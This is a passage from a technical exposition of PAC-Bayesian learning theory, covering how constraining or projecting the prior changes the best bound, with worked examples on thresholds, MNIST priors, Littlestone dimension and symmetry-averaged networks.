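and takes U to be the hypotheses with training error between this r and r + 1/n. No posterior can have a bound below the minimum of this expression. If p doesn't fall across that narrow band, the bound for P_U exceeds the minimum by at most 1/n and one further log n under the root. To a good approximation, then, the best bound follows from the density p alone. Langford and McAllester had used similar information for finite classes. Their bound takes the training error of the chosen hypothesis and a histogram of training errors across the class, and in most cases it is significantly tighter than bounds that use only the size of the class.

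### The exact condition for a tighter bound

Conditioning the prior on A reduces the KL term by the same amount for every posterior supported on A, but it excludes all other posteriors, which may include the best one. For the linear form of the bound with λ fixed, we can calculate the net effect exactly.

In the smallest linear bound, only the term −(1/λ)·log E_P[exp(−λR̂)] involves the prior. Replacing P with P_A therefore lowers the minimum by

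(1/λ)·log( E_{P_A}[exp(−λR̂)] / E_P[exp(−λR̂)] )

Now let Q̂ be the Gibbs posterior on the full space. Summing its weights over A gives

Q̂(A) = P(A)·E_{P_A}[exp(−λR̂)] / E_P[exp(−λR̂)]

Comparing the two expressions,

improvement in the best linear bound = (1/λ)·log( Q̂(A)/P(A) )

The bound gets tighter if Q̂(A) is greater than P(A) and looser if it is smaller, so a constraint helps only if the data raise the weight of A. The formula has one term for each of the two operations. Confinement raises the minimum by log(1/Q̂(A))/λ, and conditioning then lowers it by log(1/P(A))/λ.

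Since Q̂(A) can't exceed 1, the improvement is at most log(1/P(A))/λ, and it reaches this value only if the Gibbs posterior lies entirely within A. There is no comparable limit on how much the bound can increase. Even if A holds nearly all the prior weight, Q̂(A) can be close to zero, and then only the range of the training error limits the increase.

The data can't raise the weight of both A and its complement, because the two weights sum to one under P and under Q̂. If restricting the learner to A tightens the bound, restricting it to everything except A must loosen it. The same holds for finer divisions. Suppose someone splits H into pieces A₁, …, A_k and picks one at random, with probabilities equal to the prior weights. The average improvement is

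(1/λ)·Σ P(A_i)·log( Q̂(A_i)/P(A_i) )

This is a negative KL divergence divided by λ, so it is never positive. A constraint chosen without knowledge of the problem therefore loosens the bound on average, or at best leaves it unchanged.

The condition carries over to the square-root form, because √(x/(2n)) is the minimum over λ of λ/(8n) + x/λ. The best square-root bound is the lowest of the best linear bounds over all λ, with log(2√n/δ) in place of log(1/δ). If Q̂(A) exceeds P(A) at the best λ for the full prior, conditioning lowers the square-root bound too. If Q̂(A) is at most P(A) at every λ, conditioning can't lower it. The same argument works for the binary kl bound, which is the minimum over λ of Catoni's sharper form.

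### A worked example

Suppose n = 1,000, λ = 200 and δ = 0.05, and A holds a thousandth of the prior weight. Good hypotheses have a training error of 0.05, and all others have a training error of 0.5. By prior weight, good hypotheses make up 10 per cent of A but only 0.001 per cent of the hypotheses outside A.

Under the full prior, the good hypotheses have total weight 0.001·0.1 + 0.999·0.00001 = 0.00010999. The others contribute almost nothing to E_P[exp(−λR̂)], because exp(−100) is much smaller than exp(−10). The first term of the bound is therefore 0.05 + log(1/0.00010999)/200 = 0.0956. Adding λ/(8n) = 0.025 and log(1/δ)/λ = 0.0150 gives 0.1356.

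With P_A as the prior, good hypotheses have weight 0.1. The first term is 0.05 + log(10)/200 = 0.0615, and the bound is 0.1015. The formula gives the same difference. Of the good hypotheses' weight, 0.0001 out of 0.00010999 lies in A, so Q̂(A) = 0.909. The data have raised the weight of A by a factor of 909, and log(909)/200 = 0.034. The largest possible improvement for a set of this size is log(1,000)/200 = 0.0345.

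Confining the learner to A without also conditioning the prior on A makes the bound slightly worse, at 0.1360, because the learner loses the few good hypotheses outside A without any compensating gain.

The next table varies the share of good hypotheses in A and keeps everything else the same.

| Good hypotheses in A, by prior weight | Bound with the full prior P | Bound with P_A |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.136 | 0.101 |
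| 0.1% | 0.147 | 0.125 |
| 0.001% | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| 0.0001% | 0.148 | 0.159 |
| none | 0.148 | 0.540 |

In every row the constraint excludes 99.9 per cent of the prior weight. The bounds with and without the constraint are equal when 0.001 per cent of the hypotheses in A are good, the same proportion as outside A. Even if only one in 1,000 hypotheses in A is good, the constraint tightens the bound considerably, because outside A only one in 100,000 is good. If A contains no good hypothesis, the bound is still valid but is higher than the error rate of a coin flip.

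A constraint that looks mild can do the same harm. Suppose that good hypotheses hold 1 per cent of the full prior weight and that the constraint removes exactly those hypotheses. Such a small exclusion could have saved at most log(1/0.99)/200, or 0.00005, but it raises the bound from 0.113 to 0.540.

The example slightly overstates the benefit of the constraint, because λ = 200 is close to the best value for P_A but too small for P. If each prior has its own best λ, fixed in advance, the bounds are 0.128 for P and 0.101 for P_A, and the improvement shrinks from 3.4 percentage points to 2.6. Under the binary kl, with Q spread over the good hypotheses that each prior allows, the bounds are 0.099 and 0.086. The constraint saves as many nats as before, but each nat adds less to the binary kl bound at low error rates, so the improvement is smaller.

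### Only the distribution of training errors matters

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, prove a more general result for bounds that depend on Q only through its average training error and a KL-type divergence from the prior. These include the linear form and the bounds of McAllester and Maurer, but not bounds that also use the variance of the losses. For every bound in this family, the smallest value over all posteriors depends only on how the training error is distributed under the prior.

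The proof takes any posterior, groups the hypotheses that have the same training error, and redistributes the posterior weight within each group in proportion to the prior. The average training error doesn't change, because weight moves only between hypotheses with equal error, and by Jensen's inequality the divergence from the prior can't rise. So finding an optimal posterior only requires choosing how much weight to give each error level. The divergence of that posterior from the prior is then a divergence between two distributions over a single number, the training error, however many parameters there are.

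This helps to explain why the KL term did not grow when experimenters used larger networks, a result that had puzzled them. They had obtained their priors by training on part of the data. Larger networks trained this way made fewer errors, so moving the posterior away from the prior could reduce the error by less. Picard-Weibel and colleagues expect the KL term to grow with the number of parameters when the prior is fixed without data and the extra parameters raise the error of a typical draw from it, even if they lower the smallest achievable error.

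The theorem implies that a constraint affects the best bound only through the distribution of training errors. A set of rotation-symmetric networks gets the same best guarantee as an arbitrary set with the same distribution of training errors, so symmetry can help only by making low training errors more common. Similarly, if the training errors under the prior have the same distribution on correctly labelled images as on randomly labelled ones, the best bound is the same for both data sets. A useful constraint set must therefore fit the real labels better than it fits noise.

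The theorem concerns the best possible posterior, but in practice a learner that searches only among Gaussian distributions over weights may end up far from it. For such a learner, the layout of the hypothesis space matters again, because good hypotheses help only if a Gaussian can cover many of them without covering too many bad ones.

A second theorem by Picard-Weibel and colleagues compares two priors. Suppose that for every error level r, the first prior gives at least as much weight as the second to hypotheses with training error at most r. Then the best bound under the first prior is no larger than the best bound under the second. To prove this, they pair draws from the two priors so that the draw from the first never has the higher error. Any reweighting of the second prior then yields a reweighting of the first with no higher average error and no higher divergence.

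Applied to P_A and P, this implies that a constraint tightens the bound or leaves it unchanged if, at every error level r, the share of A with training error at most r is at least as large as the share of the full prior. The first two rows of the table satisfy this condition. It applies regardless of which λ or form of the bound is used, whereas Q̂(A) > P(A) can hold at one λ and fail at another.

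A prior with a higher average training error can give a tighter bound. Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an example with n = 500, δ = 0.05 and λ = 100. One prior splits its weight equally between a perfect predictor and one that errs half the time, so its average training error is 0.25. Another puts all its weight on a single predictor with a training error of 0.1. The first prior gives a bound of 0.062 and the second a bound of 0.155. The first prior's bad predictor hardly affects the bound because moving all the posterior's weight to the perfect predictor adds only log 2 to the KL divergence. Excluding only very bad hypotheses may therefore greatly reduce the prior's average training error but barely tighten the bound.

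### How much prior weight a good guarantee needs

The same reasoning shows what a constraint has to achieve for a given target. To certify a risk of at most G, the smallest linear bound must be at most G. Rearranging this requirement gives

E_P[exp(−λR̂)] ≥ exp( −λG + λ²/(8n) ) / δ

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4nG, where it equals exp(−2nG²)/δ, so the left-hand side must be at least this large whatever λ the designer picks. If G is below √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), this minimum exceeds 1 and no prior can reach it. Otherwise, Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that for every α between 0 and 1, the prior must put a weight of at least α·exp(−2nG²)/δ on hypotheses with training error at most G/(1−α).

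They apply this to MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in ten classes. To certify an error of 1.5 per cent with δ = 0.035, the prior must give a weight of more than 5.3 × 10⁻¹² to predictors with a training error below 1.65 per cent. A numerical calculation gives a stricter requirement, a weight of 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ on predictors with an error below 1 per cent.

A prior without knowledge of the digits may put far less weight than this on good predictors. If the prior assigns each image's class independently at random, the chance of an error rate below 1.65 per cent is less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. If the prior instead sorts the images perfectly into ten groups and only assigns the ten names at random, the assignment is right with probability 1/10!, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is enough. With 20 equal groups, two for each digit, and a label drawn at random for each group, the weight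 on good predictors is only about 10⁻²⁰, which is too little.

In the 20-group case, there are 10²⁰ ways to label the groups. If the designer knows which pairs of groups contain the same digit and requires both groups in each pair to have the same label, 10¹⁰ labellings remain. The correct one is among them, and its weight rises from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰. The prior now meets the requirement, and with the best λ fixed in advance the linear bound falls from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent. If the designer instead pairs the groups wrongly, so that every pair contains two different digits, the constraint excludes just as many labellings. But every remaining labelling gets at least half the images wrong, and the bound rises above 50 per cent.

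Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that deep networks have a natural data-free prior that gives good predictors enough probability. For example, if a very wide network has many layers and its weights are drawn from a suitably scaled Gaussian prior, its output hardly depends on its input, so the prior puts almost all its probability on useless predictors. They conclude that a tight PAC-Bayesian bound does little to explain why a network generalises, because the explanation lies in whatever made the prior favour good predictors.

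The MNIST figures, however, depend heavily on the linear form, which is loose at low error rates. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would require less of the prior. The binary kl is one such bound. If the prior gives a weight of 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ to predictors with at most 1 per cent training error, a learner can confine its posterior to them with a KL divergence of 47.9 nats from the prior, and the binary kl then certifies an error of 1.5 per cent. The linear form requires a weight more than ten orders of magnitude larger at the same error level. For predictors with no training errors, a weight of about 10⁻³⁹⁰ is enough. In the 20-group example, the binary kl certifies an error of 0.09 per cent without any constraint, and the correct pairing lowers this to 0.05 per cent.

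## Is a small hypothesis class enough?

Outside PAC-Bayesian theory, shrinking a hypothesis class never increases the complexity term. For example, removing hypotheses lowers log|H| in the finite-class bound. Two other measures of class size extend the idea to infinite classes.

### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of assigning two labels to those points, some hypothesis in the class produces that labelling. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. A class of VC dimension d can label n points in at most (n+1)^d ways, even if it contains infinitely many hypotheses. With high probability, the gap between risk and training error is at most of order √(d/n) for every hypothesis in the class.

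*From Approximation to Emergence* explains why a finite VC dimension is also necessary for learning. If a class shatters arbitrarily large sets, the correct labels on such a set may be arbitrary, so a learner cannot infer the remaining labels from the examples it has seen. For neural networks, however, the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, so *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) calls the resulting bounds vacuous for very large networks that generalise well in practice.

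*Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class can fit random noise. Let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. Then

Rad(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ·h(xᵢ) ]

where the average is over both the inputs and the signs. If hypotheses output +1 or −1, this equals 1 minus twice the lowest error rate that H can reach on coin-flip labels, on average. A single hypothesis has complexity 0, and a class that shatters every sample has complexity 1. With probability at least 1−δ, for all h in H,

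R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Rad(H) + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) )

Shrinking a class can't increase either measure. If A is a subset of H, then H shatters every set that A shatters, and a maximum over A can't exceed a maximum over H. So for any hypothesis in A, the bound computed for A is at least as tight as the one computed for H. But shrinking the class may raise the lowest training error and the lowest achievable risk.

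### A physical constraint on a reservoir model

Etienam, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this property in *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* to argue that physical constraints help generalisation. They train neural networks to replace a slow simulator of an oil and gas reservoir, which they divide into 113,344 grid cells. The network takes the pressure and the water, oil and gas saturation in every cell and predicts their values at the next time step. The constraint set contains the networks whose mean squared violation of the discretised flow equations is at most 1/κ, so a larger κ means a stricter constraint.

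Etienam and colleagues prove that the constrained class has a Rademacher complexity no larger than that of the full class, because it is a subset of the full class. The same proof would work for any constraint, including a requirement that the networks violate the flow equations. They add that the two complexities are equal only if the constraint is non-binding, but this is false in general. A set of functions has the same Rademacher complexity as its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its members. A constraint could therefore exclude many of those averages and leave the complexity unchanged.

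According to the second half of the proposition, the constraint lowers the logarithm of the covering number (the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the class) by at least C·√κ·ε^(−d), for positive constants C and d. This can't hold for every κ if some network in the class obeys the equations exactly. The constrained class then always contains that network, so the logarithm is never negative, but the claimed reduction grows without limit as κ increases.

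The proposition therefore shows that the physical constraint doesn't raise the complexity term, but not that it lowers it. The simulator's output satisfies the flow equations, which is a good reason to expect accurate networks to remain in the constrained class, but the proof doesn't use this fact. The proof also involves no prior or KL divergence, so it can't be carried over to a PAC-Bayesian bound.

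### A small class that defeats every prior

The class of thresholds on a line is the simplest test of whether a small hypothesis class is enough for PAC-Bayes. The inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to N, and the threshold h_k labels x as −1 if x ≤ k and +1 if x > k. The class has VC dimension 1 because no threshold can label a smaller number +1 and a larger one −1.

Thresholds are also easy to learn. If the labels come from a true threshold t and the learner puts its own threshold at the largest example labelled −1, it errs only on inputs above its threshold and no larger than t. The risk is therefore at most ε if any example falls in the shortest interval ending at t that has probability at least ε. (If there is no such interval, the risk is below ε anyway.) All n examples miss this interval with probability at most exp(−nε). With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the risk is at most 0.003, whatever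 the value of N. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019) points out a flaw in textbook versions of this argument, which use an interval of probability exactly ε, because a discrete distribution may have no such interval.

A PAC-Bayesian bound with a fixed prior over thresholds can't match this. N−1 thresholds each separate a different pair of neighbouring inputs, so at least one of them, h_k, has prior weight at most 1/(N−1). Let the data consist only of inputs k and k+1, each with probability one half, with labels −1 and +1. Every threshold other than h_k then has risk one half. A posterior over thresholds with risk at most 1/4 must therefore give h_k a weight of at least one half, so its divergence from the prior is at least ½·log(N−1) − log 2, which grows without limit as N increases.

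The argument has a loophole, because the prior in a PAC-Bayesian bound may depend on the unknown distribution. A prior adapted to this distribution would put all its weight on h_k and incur no divergence. In 2020, Livni and Moran, in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved that thresholds defeat even priors of this kind. Let log⁽ⁿ⁾ be the logarithm applied n times, and define

Φ = log⁽ⁿ⁾(N) / (10n/γ)^(3n)

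Their theorem covers all whole numbers n and N above 1 and every γ between 0 and 1. For any learning algorithm that takes n examples, there is a distribution, on which some threshold has zero risk, such that for every prior P, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample,

KL(Q‖P) = Ω̃( (γ²/n²)·log(Φ/n) )  or  R(Q) > 1/2 − γ − n/Φ

The symbol Ω̃ means "at least a constant times this, up to logarithmic factors". For a fixed n, Φ grows without limit as N does, which gives a simpler corollary for thresholds on the natural numbers. For every algorithm and every number B, there is a distribution of the same kind such that, for any prior P, with probability at least 1/16, KL(Q‖P) > B or R(Q) > 1/4.

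With 50 examples, any learner that outputs a threshold consistent with the sample has risk below 1/4 at least 99 per cent of the time. On the hard distribution, its divergence KL(Q‖P) therefore exceeds B on at least 5 per cent of samples. The theorem doesn't rule out a good certificate on the other samples. Reviewers objected in the NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) that much tighter bounds than the square-root form exist. Livni and Moran replied that the binary-kl bound can fail too. Any bound that increases with KL(Q‖P) up to the maximum loss also fails once the divergence is large enough.

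### Why knowing the distribution does not help

The theorem fixes the algorithm first, then the distribution, then the prior. The order matters because no single distribution is hard for every algorithm. If the designer knows the input distribution and it is continuous, thresholds at 100 evenly spaced quantiles are enough to ensure that one of them disagrees with the true threshold on at most 0.5 per cent of inputs. A learner that chooses among these 100 thresholds, with a uniform prior over them, has a divergence of at most log 100, or 4.6 nats. With n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and a training error of 0.5 per cent, the binary-kl bound is about 2.5 per cent.

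An algorithm that doesn't know the input distribution has to work for every distribution, so its output must follow the sample closely. Suppose the n training inputs are drawn uniformly from 1 to N, and the algorithm's posterior puts all its weight on thresholds at those inputs. Under any fixed prior P, the total weight of these thresholds is at most n/N on average. By Markov's inequality, it is at most 2n/N on at least half of all samples, and for those samples the divergence of the posterior from P is at least log(N/(2n)). This holds even if P depends on the input distribution, because P is fixed before the sample is drawn.

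Other algorithms may avoid tying their output to particular inputs. Livni and Moran handle these with Ramsey theory, the branch of combinatorics that studies regular patterns inside large structures. They show that the algorithm behaves almost uniformly on some subset of at least Φ of the N inputs. Within this subset, the probability that it labels x as +1 depends, to within γ/(5n), only on the labels, the order of the training inputs and the position of x among them. The hard distribution is uniform on this subset, with the true threshold in the middle.

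A successful learner must label most inputs below the middle −1 and most inputs above it +1. Its probability of answering +1 is nearly constant between neighbouring training inputs, so it must jump by about 1/n or more at some training input. If that input moves without passing its neighbours, the jump moves with it. The posteriors for different positions of the input differ so much that no prior can be close to most of them, and the divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of possible positions.

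Livni and Moran apply their result to the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. When inputs are drawn from a distribution on a line and labelled by a threshold, this rule learns as quickly as any consistent threshold learner. No algorithm whose PAC-Bayesian bound stays small can match it on every such distribution.

### How large the domain has to be

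The theorem has no practical effect for numbers stored on a computer. Even with n = 2 and γ = 1/4, Φ exceeds 1 only if log log N is more than 2.6 × 10¹¹, and log log N is only 3.8 for N = 2⁶⁴. A uniform prior over 2⁶⁴ thresholds gives each a penalty of 44.4 nats. With 1,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the binary-kl bound is 5.0 per cent. This is usable, though the elementary argument gives a tighter bound of 0.3 per cent.

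Livni and Moran describe the weak dependence on N as perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. The result implies that the number of examples needed for a useful PAC-Bayesian guarantee grows at least like log* N, the number of times one must apply the logarithm to N to get a value of 1 or below. They left open whether about that many examples would be enough.

Later work identified the relevant property of a class as its *Littlestone dimension*. This is the depth of the largest complete tree of questions of the form "what is the label of x?", in which each question may depend on earlier answers and every possible sequence of answers fits some hypothesis. For thresholds, the tree is a binary search. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (2026) gives a short proof that thresholds on N points have Littlestone dimension log₂(N+1), rounded down, although their VC dimension is 1 for every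 N.

*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) collects results from several groups which together show that a class can avoid the failure if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. Avoiding the failure means having a learner whose divergence from a prior, which may depend on the distribution, grows more slowly than n. The Littlestone dimension is finite for thresholds on a finite domain but infinite for thresholds on all natural numbers.

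The same condition determines whether a class has a learner with approximate differential privacy, meaning that changing one training example barely changes the distribution of the output. Livni and Moran adapted their proof from a 2019 result on private learning. The two problems may still need different numbers of examples, because the equivalence concerns only whether learners exist. For privacy, *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (2026) proves that about d·log d examples suffice for Littlestone dimension d, at fixed accuracy and privacy levels. It is still unknown whether a number of examples polynomial in the VC dimension and log* d would suffice.

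### Priors that see a ghost sample

Another response is to base the prior on a separate pool of unlabelled inputs. A designer can estimate the 100 quantiles from the pool and have the learner choose among those thresholds. The ordinary bound still applies because the pool is independent of the training sample. Livni and Moran's theorem doesn't cover this learner because the learner uses more than the n labelled examples.

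The second method needs no extra data. Imagine n further examples, called a *ghost sample*, and pair each with one training example. The prior may depend on all n pairs, but not on which member of each pair is the training example. Given the pairs, n fair coin flips decide that. For a fixed hypothesis, the ghost error minus the training error is then an average of n terms with random signs, and

E_flips[ exp( λ(R_ghost(h) − R̂(h)) ) ] ≤ exp( λ²/(2n) )

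The prior doesn't depend on the flips, so the earlier proof still goes through, and averaging over the ghost sample gives a *conditional* PAC-Bayesian bound:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + λ/(2n) + ( E_ghost[KL(Q‖P)] + log(1/δ) ) / λ

The ghost sample doesn't have to be collected if the divergence has a known upper bound. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) shows that for a class of VC dimension d, some learner that minimises training error has a divergence of at most d·log(2n). The class can label the 2n points in only a limited number of ways, and the prior spreads its weight over one hypothesis for each labelling. The learner must break ties consistently so that it always picks one of these hypotheses. For thresholds, it can return the smallest threshold that minimises training error.

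With 1,000 examples, the divergence for thresholds is at most log 2,000, or 7.6 nats, for every N. With δ = 0.05 and the best λ fixed in advance, the conditional bound exceeds the training error by 0.146. The Rademacher bound is tighter. The Rademacher complexity of thresholds at this sample size is at most about 0.05, and the total gap is 0.09.

Grünwald and colleagues credit Audibert's 2004 thesis and Catoni's 2007 monograph, *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, with introducing priors of this kind. The monograph gives an example in which a classifier compares k measurements with k thresholds. On n training examples, the possible threshold settings fall into at most (n+1)^k groups, and all settings in the same group behave identically on those examples.

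Grünwald and colleagues mainly contribute a faster rate. Their complexity term shrinks like (log n)/n instead of √((log n)/n) if some threshold is perfect, or if labels are wrong at random with a constant probability below one half. But the constants are large. For a perfect threshold and n = 1,000, their bound on the average gap over samples is 0.22. The version that holds with probability 0.95 contains a term that stays above 1 until n reaches about 270,000.

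Conditional bounds build the classical count of labellings into the prior, so the size of the class matters again. A constraint that lowers the VC dimension d also lowers d·log(2n).

### Which classes have a good fixed prior

For fixed priors, Moran and colleagues prove an exact condition. A class has a learner whose divergence grows more slowly than n, from one prior that works for every distribution, if and only if there are priors P_n and a polynomial q such that

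P_n( hypotheses with no training errors ) ≥ 1/q(n)

for every sample of size n that some hypothesis in the class fits perfectly. One direction is simple. The learner draws hypotheses from P_n until one fits the sample. Its posterior is the prior conditioned on the hypotheses that fit, so its divergence is at most log q(n). If q(n) = n² and n = 1,000, this is 13.8 nats, and with δ = 0.05 the binary-kl bound is 2.1 per cent. The condition extends the prior-weight requirement of Picard-Weibel and colleagues from a single data set to every data set the class can fit.

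Thresholds on the natural numbers don't meet the condition, but an assumption about the data can fix this without removing any thresholds. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the true threshold is not near either end, and no input falls within 0.01 of it. Thresholds in that gap make no errors. A uniform prior gives the gap a weight of 0.02, so the divergence is at most log 50, or 3.9 nats, and the bound for 1,000 examples is 1.1 per cent. Moran and colleagues note that linear classifiers in higher dimensions also have a suitable learner if the data keep a minimum distance from the boundary. By contrast, deleting half of the thresholds at random would hardly change the bound, because the share of good ones would stay about the same.

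## Do models with built-in symmetry get tighter bounds?

If rotating a photograph of a shoe never makes it a photograph of a shirt, a classifier doesn't need rules whose answer changes with the angle. The designer usually can't exclude these rules by conditioning a Gaussian prior over weights on symmetry, because symmetric networks usually have probability zero under that prior. The designer has to project every hypothesis to a symmetric version of itself instead, which changes the prior, the posterior and the errors at the same time.

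### Groups, orbits and averages

A *group* is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of an image about its centre. The group *acts* on the inputs if each transformation g turns each input x into an input gx, and applying two transformations in turn has the same effect as applying their combination. The *orbit* of x is the set of all inputs gx. Under rotation, the orbit of an image is the set of all its rotated copies.

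A hypothesis f is *invariant* if f(gx) = f(x) for every group element g and input x. It is *equivariant* if f(gx) = g·f(x). For example, if a network traces the outline of a shoe in a photograph, turning the photograph by 30 degrees should turn the outline by 30 degrees. Invariance is the special case in which the group leaves outputs unchanged.

Averaging makes any real-valued hypothesis invariant. For the four quarter turns of an image, with r a turn by 90 degrees, the averaged hypothesis is

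T f(x) = ¼·[ f(x) + f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x) ]

Rotating x by 90 degrees only reorders the four terms. If f is already invariant, T does not change it. For continuous rotations, an integral over all angles replaces the sum.

### A projection cannot raise the divergence

Let TP be the distribution of T(h) when h is drawn from the prior P, and let TQ be the same for the posterior Q. If the designer fixes T before seeing the data, TP is a valid prior, and every PAC-Bayesian bound applies with TP as the prior and TQ as the posterior.

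Suppose H is finite. For each projected hypothesis t, let P(h|t) be the share of h in the prior weight of all hypotheses that T sends to t. Then P(h) = TP(t)·P(h|t), and the same holds for Q. Taking the logarithm of the ratio Q(h)/P(h) and averaging under Q gives the *chain rule*:

KL(Q‖P) = KL(TQ‖TP) + Σ TQ(t)·KL( Q(·|t) ‖ P(·|t) )

where the sum runs over all t. Every term of the sum is at least zero, so KL(TQ‖TP) ≤ KL(Q‖P). This is the *data-processing inequality*. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, first used it to compare symmetric networks with ordinary ones, and proved a general version by the same route.

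The divergence stays the same only if the ratio Q(h)/P(h) is constant across each set of hypotheses that T merges. Otherwise it drops. An invertible map doesn't merge any hypotheses, so it leaves the divergence unchanged.

An example in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (Beck and Ochs, 2026) shows where the drop comes from. The hypotheses are linear rules w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the group swaps the two inputs. Averaging replaces both weights with their mean. The prior is a standard Gaussian, and the posterior is the same Gaussian with a new centre. Beck and Ochs work out the first row below, and the other two follow from the same formula.

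| Centre of the posterior | KL before averaging | KL after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the learner has found a symmetric rule, so averaging does not reduce the divergence. In the third, it has found the rule x₁ − x₂, which averages to zero. The divergence is then zero because the projected posterior no longer contains anything learned from the data.

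With many inputs, the width of the posterior matters too. Lyle and colleagues average a linear model with k weights over all orderings of its inputs, which leaves one free weight. If k = 100 and the posterior is half as wide as the prior, averaging reduces the part of the KL divergence due to the difference in width from 31.8 nats to 0.3. The part due to the difference between their centres does not fall if the learned weights are already equal.

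The data-processing inequality compares a posterior with its own projection, but a learner can choose any posterior. The smallest linear bound depends on the prior only through E_P[exp(−λR̂(h))]. Under the projected prior, this average becomes E_P[exp(−λR̂(T(h)))]. So

improvement in the best linear bound = (1/λ)·log( E_P[exp(−λR̂(T(h)))] / E_P[exp(−λR̂(h))] )

The KL divergence no longer appears. The best bound can't get worse if averaging raises no hypothesis's training error, but it does get worse if averaging raises every hypothesis's training error, no matter how much the divergence of any particular posterior falls.

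### Many weights, one function

The map from a network's weights to the function it computes also merges hypotheses. Two weight settings that give the same function make the same errors, so the resulting reduction in KL does not lower accuracy.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect in ReLU networks, whose units output max(z, 0). Its simplest example is f(x) = w₂·max(w₁x, 0). Multiplying w₁ by a positive number c and dividing w₂ by c leaves f unchanged. Suppose the prior is a standard Gaussian on both weights, and the posterior has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 in each. The divergence is 1 nat. Rescaling the posterior changes the divergence to c² + 1/c² − 1, which is 99 nats for c = 10, although every prediction keeps the same distribution.

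Measuring the divergence between distributions over functions would remove this arbitrariness, and by the data-processing inequality it would never loosen the bound. But nobody knows how to compute this divergence for a realistic network. Even the product of two independent Gaussian weights is not Gaussian, and different paths through a network share weights. Rouchouse and colleagues instead search for the rescaling that gives the smallest divergence between distributions over weights. They can choose it after training because the bound holds for all posteriors at once and every rescaled posterior makes the same predictions. For Gaussian priors centred at zero, they prove that there is a single best rescaling and that adjusting one neuron at a time converges to it.

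The experiments used fully connected networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights on MNIST, and a convolutional network with about 5.2 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Rescaling typically cut the KL divergence to a quarter of its original value and halved the bound, and it made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. It did this without excluding any functions or changing any predictions.

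This saving is possible only because the posterior was Gaussian. The Gibbs posterior rescales the prior probability of each hypothesis according to its training error alone, so the ratio of posterior to prior is the same for all weight vectors that give the same function. Merging those vectors therefore doesn't tighten the bound, and the best possible bound is the same in weight space and function space.

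### Averaging the model or augmenting the data

Designers who want a rotation-invariant classifier can use two general methods. *Data augmentation* adds rotated copies of the training images, with their labels unchanged. *Feature averaging* averages the network's outputs over rotations of the input, as T does. Lyle and colleagues compare the two methods, assuming that the group is compact, which allows a uniform distribution over it, and that the data are invariant, so each image is equally likely to occur at any angle.

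Augmentation then gives a less variable estimate of the risk. The rotated copies are not independent examples, so the ordinary proof doesn't apply, but Lyle and colleagues show that Catoni's sharper bound still holds with the augmented training error. The KL term stays the same because augmentation doesn't merge any hypotheses.

Augmentation doesn't guarantee an invariant network either. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and tested them on rotated pictures of clothing. As training went on, the predictions varied less across rotations of a digit but more across rotations of a piece of clothing.

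Feature averaging lowers the KL term, and it also lowers the risk if the loss is convex in the prediction. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of an average prediction is at most the average loss. The 0–1 loss is not convex, and Lyle and colleagues give a counterexample in which averaging makes a nearly perfect classifier wrong everywhere. For a simpler example, suppose a two-class model sees an input at each of the four quarter turns. It gives the correct class a score of 0.6 at three angles and 0 at the fourth, and predicts whichever class scores above 0.5, so it errs at one angle in four. The averaged score is 0.45, so the averaged model errs at all four. The squared error of the score, which is convex, falls from 0.37 to 0.30.

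The KL term supports the conclusion that feature averaging gives a bound at least as tight as data augmentation does. For classification, this conclusion also requires that averaging not raise the training error.

Averaging over every rotation may take too much computation, so practitioners often sample a few. The divergence then lies between the original value and the fully averaged one. An additional sample can raise the divergence, although Lyle and colleagues state that it never does. For example, averaging over 0 and 180 degrees merges hypotheses, but adding 90 degrees makes the map invertible. The four averages on an orbit add up to the total of the four original outputs, and subtracting three times any average from this total gives the output that the average left out. The divergence therefore goes back up to its original value.

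The right symmetry can tighten the bound substantially. In another of their examples, the hypotheses are all functions from k bits to one bit, with equal prior weights, and the posterior is uniform over the functions that fit the data. The divergence is then log 2 for each distinct input seen. With k = 10 and 1,000 random examples, a learner sees about 638 distinct inputs, so the divergence is about 442 nats and the binary-kl bound is 0.36 for δ = 0.05. If the label depends only on how many bits are 1, the designer can restrict the prior to functions of that count. There are eleven possible counts, so the divergence is at most 7.6 nats and the bound is at most 0.015.

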